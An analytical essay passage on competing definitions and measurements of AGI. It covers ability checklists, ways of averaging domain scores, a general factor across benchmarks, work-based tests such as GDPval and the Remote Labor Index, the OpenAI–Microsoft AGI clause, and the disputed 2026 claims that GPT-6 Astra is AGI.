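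These results are also old, and the 57% score, from a 2025 model, doesn't measure current AI. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although OpenAI had released newer models. Those models would probably do better in some domains, especially on-the-spot reasoning, given how much ARC scores have risen.

AI systems' abilities are still uneven, although the earlier scores are out of date. Researchers often call a pattern of very strong and very weak abilities in one system "jagged". The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) lists results for GPT-6 Astra that range from 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems to 72.6% on operating a computer, 59.3% on complex professional tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows. According to Huxiu, Astra excels where the rules are clear and the answers checkable, and often fails at long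 tasks with vague goals. That explanation fits the scores, but the tests do not all use the same human standard. A score of 41% on a test that most office workers fail would be more impressive than 97% on an easy one.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model's strengths can hide its weaknesses. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, but users could paste a whole project into its input and get answers that drew on all of it. The researchers call such workarounds "capability contortions", and argue that this one takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that take weeks.

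An agent that saves notes to a file is a harder case. If it writes down a shopping list on Monday and reads it back on Tuesday, it can answer one of the paper's sample questions about memory. Burnell and colleagues would give it credit, because they test how well a system keeps track of information and deliberately ignore how it does so. Hendrycks and colleagues might regard the file as another contortion, since they want memory that builds up through experience, perhaps by continually adjusting the model itself. Burnell's answer seems more consistent with a definition based on what systems can do. The agent should lose marks only where it fails, for example if it cannot find the right note among ten thousand.

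### The problem with averages

Hendrycks and colleagues combine the domain scores into a single total by taking their arithmetic mean. A system with 100% on nine domains and 0% on memory storage would score 90%. They discuss this case and say the system would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the score for each domain alongside the total.

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it zero. The harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, lowers the result even more when some scores are low. The table shows all three means for a system with perfect scores in nine domains.

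| Score on the tenth domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% |
| 1% | 90% | 63% | 9% |
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The arithmetic mean falls only slightly when a system loses an entire ability, while the geometric mean falls to 0% but then jumps to 63% when the system gains a single point in that ability.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing between them. All three belong to one family:

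M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores, n is the number of domains, and p controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and −1 the harmonic mean, and as p approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean. Fourati averages M(p) over p from −1 to 1 to get a coherence score. M(p) stays the same for a system with equal scores in every domain, but falls as p decreases if the scores are uneven.

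| Model | Arithmetic mean | p = 0.5 | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

(Fourati gives GPT-5 an arithmetic mean of 58%, one point higher than the total above.)

GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, because it scores zero for memory storage. Fourati gets 16% by replacing every zero with a floor of one millionth of full marks, which keeps the formula from breaking down. A floor of one billionth would cut the 16% to about 8% and lower the coherence score too. With the millionth floor, a system with nine perfect domains and one zero gets a geometric mean of 25% and a coherence score of about 38%. Fourati describes the floor as the smallest competence a test could detect, but no test of memory is accurate to one part in a million.

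As evidence for the measure, Fourati notes that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, closer to the model's 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence because a benchmark score depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles, so two scores can be close without measuring the same thing. Fourati also applied the formula to 17 existing benchmarks, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 67%. That score can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 24%, because the tests are different and include nothing comparable to the memory domain on which GPT-5 scored zero. Fourati cautions that such a score covers only the abilities tested.

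The idea behind the measure is sound, since a system that cannot remember anything new would be useless for much human work, however good its mathematics. But the formula treats every domain as equally essential. A deaf person who had mastered the other nine domains would have the same profile as the amnesiac system and the same geometric mean of 0%, yet nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. The strict means give even stranger results when applied to narrower skills. Fourati finds that GPT-5's hearing score falls from 60% to almost zero because it got no marks for rhythm or musical judgement, even though it got full marks for recognising speech.

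Another option is to set a minimum for each ability instead of averaging. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and requires a system's worst result in each family to pass a threshold. Testers could then set a high threshold for memory and a low one for music. They would still have to defend each threshold, but readers could see which abilities the testers considered essential.

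### Whether human tests work on machines

All these proposals assume that a list of abilities drawn up for people also suits machines. In 2023, Morris and colleagues warned that many psychological tests may lack construct validity for computer systems. Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to AI, and note that AI already has abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers.

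GPT-4 got full marks for writing but none for working with individual letters, such as filling in the missing letter in "do_r". A person who writes good essays can do that, because people learn letters first. A language model reads tokens, which are often whole words, so it can learn to write without learning to spell. Tests for people can be short partly because one ability is good evidence of another, but that inference may fail for a machine.

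Speed is also an awkward case. Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the total AGI score, as the theory of human abilities suggests, so moving a model to a faster computer could raise its score. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties because it also depends on a system's hardware and network connection.

Still, if AGI means an AI that can do what human minds can do, human abilities are the right things to test, however the AI works internally. But it would be a mistake to test an AI for only a few of them and assume it has the rest, even though that is reasonable with a person.

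### A general factor in AI scores

In psychology, "general intelligence" refers to a single factor, called g, rather than a checklist of abilities. Charles Spearman proposed g in 1904 to explain his observation that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even very different ones. In studies of people, one factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores. Psychologists still disagree about whether g is a real capacity of the mind or only a convenient summary of the correlations between test scores.

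In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for the same pattern in AI. The data covered 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but 58% of the scores were missing. Only 19 models had results on all five of the main tests, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. If the models differed only in being better or worse at everything, one sum would capture all the variation.

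| Models | Number | Variation captured by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 19 | 90% |
| All models, after removing the steady improvement over time | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

The 90% figure is inflated because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, which alone makes scores rise together. Even without that trend, one factor explains more of the variation in scores than it usually does in people. Krakauer cites a larger study by Ilić and Gignac, with 591 models, in which one factor explained 66% of the variation.

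The "fall" in the title is the drop from 92% to 77%. Krakauer attributes it to companies moving away from a common recipe of ever larger models and starting to specialise, for example in programming. This is plausible, but with only seven models in each period, one unusual model could shift the result. To check for chance patterns, Krakauer compared the real scores with 10,000 shuffled versions. A single general factor passed this check in both periods, and a second factor never did. For models released after September 2024, the figure was 64% on four tests, but there were only four models, too few for the check to work.

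Krakauer also reports that most of the tests become negatively correlated once the general factor is removed, and takes this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. The method itself produces much of that result. The five tests have almost equal weights in the general factor, so after it is subtracted, each model's five leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, and higher scores on some tests have to be offset by lower scores on others. With five tests, that alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer's figure is −0.24. The overall negative pattern therefore isn't evidence of specialisation, though some individual pairs of tests may still reflect it.

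The cause of the general factor is also uncertain. Unlike people who take an intelligence test, AI models share much of their training text, and some are improved versions of earlier models. Their developers also often aim for high scores on the benchmarks used in the study. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the factor "artificial general achievement", because it looked more like accumulated knowledge than an ability to solve new problems.

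Krakauer suggests treating the claim that a model is approaching AGI as a claim about these correlations. That seems wrong, because a general factor describes how test-takers in a group differ and gives little information about what any one of them can do. Models that were all poor at everything could show a very strong general factor if some were slightly less poor than others. If every model got full marks on every test, there would be no differences to analyse and so no general factor.

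## Definitions based on economically valuable work

A system could do well on tests of memory, reasoning and other mental abilities and still be unable to hold a job. Some definitions therefore start from work. In the best known, from the Charter that OpenAI published in April 2018, AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". One attraction of this approach is that wages already show what work people will pay for, so nobody has to draw up and defend a list of abilities. But nearly every phrase in the definition is ambiguous, which had practical consequences because a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended for years on whether AGI had arrived.

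### The Charter definition, phrase by phrase

"Highly autonomous" excludes a system that works well only while someone directs it, because autonomy is a separate requirement from competence. OpenAI did not specify how much autonomy is enough. "Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. If a program writes a slightly worse report than a consultant for a hundredth of the price, clients would disagree about whether it outperforms the consultant.

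"Humans" most naturally means people who do the job for a living, since average adults can't fill a tooth or translate a contract from Finnish. That leaves open whether these workers are typical or outstanding, and whether they have AI tools of their own. METR settles the first question in its own definition by requiring "expert level" work.

What counts as "most" work depends on the unit of measurement, such as jobs or wages. Suppose an economy has six cleaners who earn $30,000 each and four lawyers who earn $150,000 each. A program that does all the lawyers' work accounts for 40% of the jobs but 77% of the wages. The Charter doesn't exclude physical work, so on a literal reading cleaning, nursing and building all count, and a system without a robot body might never reach "most" of the jobs. METR avoids this problem by counting only non-physical work, but it requires a system to do the "vast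 majority" of that work, including projects that take months.

"Economically valuable" is the hardest phrase to apply in OpenAI's definition, because automation changes what work is worth. Suppose employers pay $100 million a year for a set of tasks, and AI takes over $60 million worth of them. If competition then cuts the price of the automated tasks by 90%, they are worth $6 million, while people still earn $40 million for the rest. AI does 60% of the work at the old prices but only 13% at the new ones. Someone using current prices could therefore conclude that AI was far from doing "most" of the work, even after it had taken over most of the original tasks by value. The obvious solution is to fix the list of tasks and their prices at some date, but OpenAI didn't specify a date.

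Some tasks, probably including condolence visits, may also lose their value if a machine does them. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) accounts for this by instructing an AI model to rate how much of each task would still need a person because people do it better, the law requires it, or handing it to AI would make it worthless.

The Charter is a statement of purpose rather than a test, and OpenAI has also described AGI in other ways. A page titled *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which requires neither autonomy nor any particular share of the economy. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 put less emphasis on AGI than the Charter did. Still, the Charter promises that OpenAI will stop competing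 with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, for instance one with a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. Judging whether a rival meets that condition requires knowing what counts as AGI.

### Nilsson's employment test

The idea of judging AI by whether it can do people's jobs is older than OpenAI. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Nilsson's view was that human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated".

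Nilsson's wording is clearer than the Charter's in two respects. "For pay" is easier to apply than "economically valuable", and "could be automated" covers work that machines could do, whether or not employers automate it. Nilsson's wording also doesn't require machines to outperform people. However, it leaves out much useful activity. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that the test ignores the unpaid tasks people do online.

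Nilsson's claim and OpenAI's definition also differ in logic. As summarised, Nilsson's claim is that if a machine has human-level intelligence, it must be possible to automate most paid tasks. It doesn't follow that automating most paid tasks would take human-level intelligence. OpenAI's definition needs this second claim as well, since anything that does enough of the work counts as AGI. *Generative AI vs. AGI* attributes both claims to Nilsson, but the second is much easier to doubt.

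### How researchers measure paid work

Most American studies start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides the economy into 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks. Software developers, for example, have 17 tasks, including analysing what users need and fixing code. Researchers can use this list to judge whether an AI can do "most" work by counting tasks, though the tasks differ enormously in how long they take and how much they pay.

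*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much AI could help with each task by simulating a worker doing it with a chatbot and estimating the time saved at every step. It found that current models could save substantial time on at least half the tasks in 47% of occupations. That is close to "most", but a tool can save a worker time without being able to do the work alone. People were making little use of Anthropic's Claude for 79% of the tasks with large predicted savings. Either workers are not yet using the models for all they can do, or the simulations are too optimistic.

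Another method is to give AI systems real tasks and have people judge the results. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from O*NET. They found that AI was improving gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few tasks. If that pattern continues, there may be no obvious moment when AI becomes able to do more than half of economically valuable work. The two best-known tests of this kind, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, compare AI systems' work with that of professionals.

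### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on work from the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, the OpenAI researchers chose the occupations with the largest total pay, provided that at least 60% of the tasks were digital. They ended up with 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors, and 30 tasks for each. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks from their own work. Other professionals then compared the results from an AI model and a human expert without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

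At launch, graders judged 47.6% of the work by the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be at least as good as the expert's. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April. These figures include ties, in which the model matched the expert but did not outperform them. In February, for example, GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties.

A high score doesn't translate directly into time saved. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who tries the model once, checks the result, and does the whole task personally if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

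M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R the time to review its work, w the chance that the work is good enough, and H the time the expert would need without AI. For GPT-5, these were roughly 4.5 minutes, 109 minutes, 39% and 404 minutes, which gives 360 minutes. GPT-5 finished a task 90 times faster than an expert, but the expert who used it saved only about 11% of the time. Even a model whose work was always good enough would make the expert only about 3.6 times faster with those review times, because someone would still have to check everything. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, since it includes no time for checking the human's work.

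OpenAI's results for *GPT-6 Astra*, released in September, include no GDPval score. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, and its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* put Claude Opus 5.5 first this autumn with an Elo rating of 1866. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If human experts are still at about 1000, where systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* places them after a revision in June, the model would beat an expert more than 99% of the time. It would be rash to take that figure literally, because the first version of this test used an AI model as the judge, and AI judges have proved much too generous on the Remote Labor Index.

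### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 projects that clients had commissioned. The researchers bought past projects from freelancers on Upwork and added some from elsewhere. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed to do the work, and what the professional delivered. Three people compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and decide whether "a reasonable client" would accept the agent's work. The automation rate is the share of projects where the majority judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

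| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 240 |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical product | Report, spreadsheet, slides | 3D model, video, design |
| Best score at launch (2025) | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | – | 15.8% |

The index's 2026 scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported them in July, with a slightly higher initial figure of 16.1% for Fable 5. The scores predate GPT-6 Astra, so they probably understate what current systems can do.

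GPT-5.5 did at least as well as professionals on 85% of the GDPval tasks but only 6% of the index's projects, so whether it can do "most" paid work depends on the sample. The difference seems to come mainly from the kind of work. The index consists largely of projects with visual or audio results, and models are weaker at these than at text. Length alone doesn't explain the gap, because success on the index didn't fall as projects got longer. The models couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but they finished some illustration and coding work in minutes. On GDPval, by contrast, the models of 2025 did worse on longer tasks.

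Failures can be hard to spot. One brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI agent as the judge, after adjusting it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges had passed 6.25%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so an AI judge may be good enough to show which system is better, but not how many jobs a system can do.

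### Tasks and jobs

Even a perfect score on both tests wouldn't show that a system could replace the people who do this work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are self-contained and come with complete instructions. An employee often has to find out what a client wants, ask a colleague where the figures are, and notice that a request conflicts with company policy. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on communication between people or on a company's own software. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management, and other work that requires dealing with clients or a team.

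Patwardhan and colleagues tested part of this difference by cutting GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Newer models may do better, but the experiment confirms that whoever writes complete instructions has already done part of the job.

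An employee's rare mistakes also add up over time, but a win rate counts every loss equally, however serious. Graders considered about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so just under 2% of all its entries were catastrophic. An employee with that error rate who did one task per working day would make about four catastrophic mistakes a year. Newer models lose less often, and Patwardhan and colleagues did not report how often the human experts made mistakes this serious.

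This objection has limits. Many freelancers live on self-contained projects, so a system that could complete nearly all of the index would be doing something close to their job. AI can also transform an occupation without being able to fill a job in it. Brand and Burnham expect that if AI systems scored highly, workers would spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. That would be a large economic change, but it falls short of "highly autonomous systems" doing the work.

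### AGI as a contract term

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that under this arrangement Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. OpenAI's only published definition of AGI, in its Charter, was too vague to settle a dispute over money.

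In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the report, an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

If the report is accurate, the threshold has little to do with intelligence. Profits depend on prices and competitors as well as on what a system can do. If two companies owned identical systems, and only one had a cheaper rival, only the other would make $100 billion. A company could also earn that much from a very good advertising program. The test is also less objective than it looks, because accounts show what a system has earned, not what it is able to earn. METR mentions a similar definition based on economic growth of 10% a year. It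 has the same weakness, since growth also depends on how quickly businesses and governments change.

Under terms the companies announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would continue until the panel did so. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first, but it would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if they were AGI. OpenAI therefore still had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to resist. A panel was a sensible choice of judge, but the announcement included no criteria for it to apply. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition was unchanged but again did not publish it, so outsiders could not tell whether the $100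 billion threshold still applied.

New terms followed on April 27, 2026. Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause was no longer in force. That inference is reasonable because the payments no longer depend on AGI, but the terms that Willison quotes don't mention the panel or explicitly cancel the clause.

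### A system too expensive to use

A system might do any office job better than the best professional but cost $10,000 an hour to run. It would meet the Charter definition if "outperform" refers to the quality of the work. It would also pass Nilsson's test, because the jobs could be automated. It would fail the reported profit test, because hardly anyone would buy it.

The Remote Labor Index measures ability and cost separately. The automation rate counts every project that an agent completes acceptably. The second measure, which Mazeika and colleagues call autoflation, is the percentage by which the total cost of the projects falls if a client always chooses the cheaper acceptable option, human or AI. In the 2026 tests, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project. If it spent the full $150 on a project for which a freelancer had charged $100, its success would raise the automation rate but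 not autoflation. This could happen often, as half the projects cost $200 or less. Costs also vary widely between models. On a set of office tasks called AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis found in June 2026 that Fable 5 had the best results and cost over $31 per task, while the cheapest model cost about four cents.

Using an AI system involves expenses beyond the cost of running it. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) argued that a system with human-level ability in any field might matter little to the economy if experts had to spend a long time adapting it to each field. It added that fear of lawsuits might lead companies to avoid a system that was nearly always better than people but occasionally failed in ways no person would.

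If a system outperforms human workers but costs 100 times as much, it makes more sense to treat it as AGI and report its cost separately, since the cost determines how much difference it would make. An employer would reasonably say that a worker who costs that much is not outperforming anybody. But if cost is part of the definition, a fall in the price of electricity could turn an ordinary system into AGI without changing anything it can do.

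### A set of narrow tools

The Charter refers to "systems" in the plural, so its definition could apply to a group of systems together or to each system separately. Suppose thousands of programs each do only one kind of task but together outperform people at most paid work. The collection is AGI on the first reading, even though no program in it is general, but not on the second, which requires each system to be able to do most of the work by itself.

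Mazeika and colleagues draw on the history of calculators to suggest how to tell a system with general abilities from a collection of narrow tools. Electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living. Those people could retrain for other work, but the calculators could not learn it. Similarly, if a collection of narrow tools took over most of today's tasks, people would move into new ones, and engineers would have to build another program for each. A system with general abilities could learn the new work, so Mazeika and colleagues expect that an AI able to do all current remote work, without having been tailored to the test, could probably do new jobs as they appeared.

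A defender of the Charter could reply that the collection would also need something to break a job into parts, pick the right program for each, and handle whatever the programs didn't cover. A program that did this well across most of the economy would itself be fairly general. This reply is convincing for jobs like project management, but less so for factory or office work that people have already divided into fixed steps. Thousands of narrow tools could do most of that work without anything resembling general intelligence, and wages would fall just as they might with AGI. The Charter definition is therefore better for predicting AI's effect on the labour market than for deciding whether a system is generally intelligent.

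## Has AGI already arrived?

In September 2026, the president of OpenAI and the head of Nvidia both said that AGI had arrived, pointing to OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Critics looked at the same test results and said it had not. Astra is a good case for testing the definitions because people disagreed much less about its scores than about what the scores meant.

### What the executives said

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. "For me personally, I do think we're there," OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026). He was less definite about whether Astra was the first AGI, saying only that "it might be about this model". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that he left users to decide, then ended the briefing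 with "Welcome to the AGI era."

When asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes the exchange from The New Stack and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Brockman's answer does clarify OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, whose April terms had not explicitly cancelled the AGI clause. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he was vaguer about the date: "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model".

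On September 6, Jensen Huang posted without hedging that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built the Texas data centre where OpenAI trained Astra. The Crusoe head had called the site's home town "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Huang's company, Nvidia, had supplied the chips and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang therefore has a reason to make the claim whether or not it is true, so his word adds little to the evidence.

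Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counted this as at least Huang's third such announcement. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March, Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company. His September post didn't mention that standard, and no one had shown that Astra met it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on another podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). In an earlier interview quoted by Windows Central, he said "we never defined that" about AGI. These remarks are odd because OpenAI's Charter contains a definition of AGI and the company's president thought AGI had arrived.

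The AGI Society found no definition, test or standard of evidence in either Brockman's or Huang's statement. The Next Web disagrees about Brockman, saying he used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". Even if he did, the phrase doesn't provide a test. In comments to Information Age, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans the phrase refers to, what the systems are smarter at, and what tools and memory they may use.

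### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since 1950. The tests are very different from one another:

- Turing's imitation game asks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation.
- The Lovelace test asks whether a machine can produce something that its designers cannot explain by how they built it.
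- The coffee test, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, asks a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.
- The Anytime Universal Intelligence Test measures how well an agent adapts to a series of computer-generated environments, and allows for agents that think at different speeds.
- Nilsson's employment test asks whether machines could do most paid work.

Astra had many results, mostly on newer benchmarks. Besides Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3 and very hard mathematics, the society lists a score of 57.2%, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, the society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. It adds that no one had directly tested Astra on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Astra could not pass some of the proposed tests alone because it is software.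 Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, for example, requires a robot body.

The missing test results don't show that Astra falls short of AGI, but anyone who calls it AGI is predicting what those results would be. Some of those predictions are safe. If an older GPT model could pass for a person in a typed conversation, Astra probably could too, though companies sometimes improve one ability at the expense of another.

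Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof. Astra's part was to formalise it, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step, and to verify it. The proof is impressive evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found it.

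Critics need to be just as careful about which model their evidence comes from. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", and described asking GPT-5.6 to move some old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but Halperin had to supervise it for three hours. Like the Navier–Stokes proof, this doesn't show what Astra can do, because a different model did the work.

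### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

The comparison also includes a test by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They drew it up at the end of 2024 for a bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. There are ten tasks:

1. Watch a new film, follow the plot and know when to laugh.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions about the characters and their motives.
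3. Write short biographies without making anything up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms.
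9. Make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same terms.
10. Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

According to the AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage regard success on eight tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Astra's results bear on a few of the tasks. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is a good sign for the last task, but that task calls for arbitrary proofs, and this is only one. ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to learning video games, but its games are much smaller than commercial ones. Judging the book or the screenplay would require a panel and much debate about taste.

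Roytburg presents the list as a concrete version of the "well-educated adult" standard, but it is much harder to meet. Hardly any well-educated adults could write an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and a system that completed all seven more ordinary tasks would still need a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery to reach eight. The list works better as a sufficient condition, because a system that passed would be hard to describe as narrow, but one that failed might still be as capable as most people.

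Marcus referred to these tasks when answering Huang, whom he accused of offering "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, an article by the consultancy Forrester, includes that answer. But Marcus also wrote, in a post titled "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra", that multiple reports suggested "a genuine advance". gleem quotes the post on a physics forum, in *On Progress Toward AGI*. Marcus felt vindicated because he had argued for years that AI needs symbolic world models, or explicit descriptions of objects and the rules they follow, and Astra was now building them.

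### The verdict under each definition

The table applies the main definitions to what was known about Astra in the weeks after its release. It also includes the loosest view, that any general-purpose language model counts as AGI, and Huang's own standard from March.

| Definition | Is Astra AGI? | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Any general-purpose language model | Yes, like the models of 2023 | None |
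| Learning new skills as efficiently as people | Not shown | How much Astra had practised similar games, and results on open-ended tasks |
| Levels of AGI, compared with skilled adults | "Emerging" at least | Percentiles for most cognitive tasks, and an agreed meaning of "most" |
| Mental abilities of a well-educated adult | Undecided | A score in each of the ten domains, especially long-term memory |
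| Most economically valuable work | Undecided | Results on paid work across many occupations, without supervision |
| Creating a $1 billion company | Not shown | Such a company |

The gap in the economic row is the most surprising, because OpenAI has its own test of professional work, GDPval. In late October the business news site EconoTimes still reported no result for Astra. A high score would have been more relevant to the Charter's definition than a score on any puzzle, but it would not have settled whether Astra meets that definition, because GDPval's tasks come with complete instructions.

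This evidence doesn't show that AGI arrived in September 2026 under any of these definitions. Under the loosest one, AGI had already existed for years, and under the others, the evidence was incomplete. Newer models have since outperformed Astra, but higher scores on the same benchmarks don't fill most of the gaps in the last column.

### Did AGI arrive with language models?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, said in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived. Their main evidence was that language models could do things no one had directly trained them to do. "We got AGI when we started to have language," Agüera y Arcas told Musser.

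Agüera y Arcas argues that a language model is not narrow in the way a chess engine is, although developers train each for a single task. The language model's task is to predict the next word, and he says that doing this well requires knowledge of nearly everything people write about. He calls the task "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. He accepts that language and reasoning are at least partly separate in people, since people with brain damage can lose the ability to speak and still do mathematics or play chess. He sees no clean separation in a language model, and so no fixed limit on the kinds of task that people can give it.

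Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four academics from different fields, made a related case in a 2026 comment in *Nature*. They argued that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person would meet that standard. Albert Einstein, for example, is considered highly intelligent even though he couldn't speak Mandarin.

This is a strong argument against anyone who rejects AGI because of a few odd failures, but it is weaker as a claim about the models of 2023. A model may accept any request without being able to carry it out, and GPT-4 scored zero on four of the ten domains in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. The history of the term doesn't support the claim either. Gubrud's original definition, from 1997, called for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain", so breadth alone was not enough even then. Agüera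 y Arcas is right that many people now say AGI when they mean superhuman intelligence. But a system could fall well short of that and still be far more capable than a chatbot that could write a passable essay but not remember the user's name the next day.

### Learning, originality and reliability

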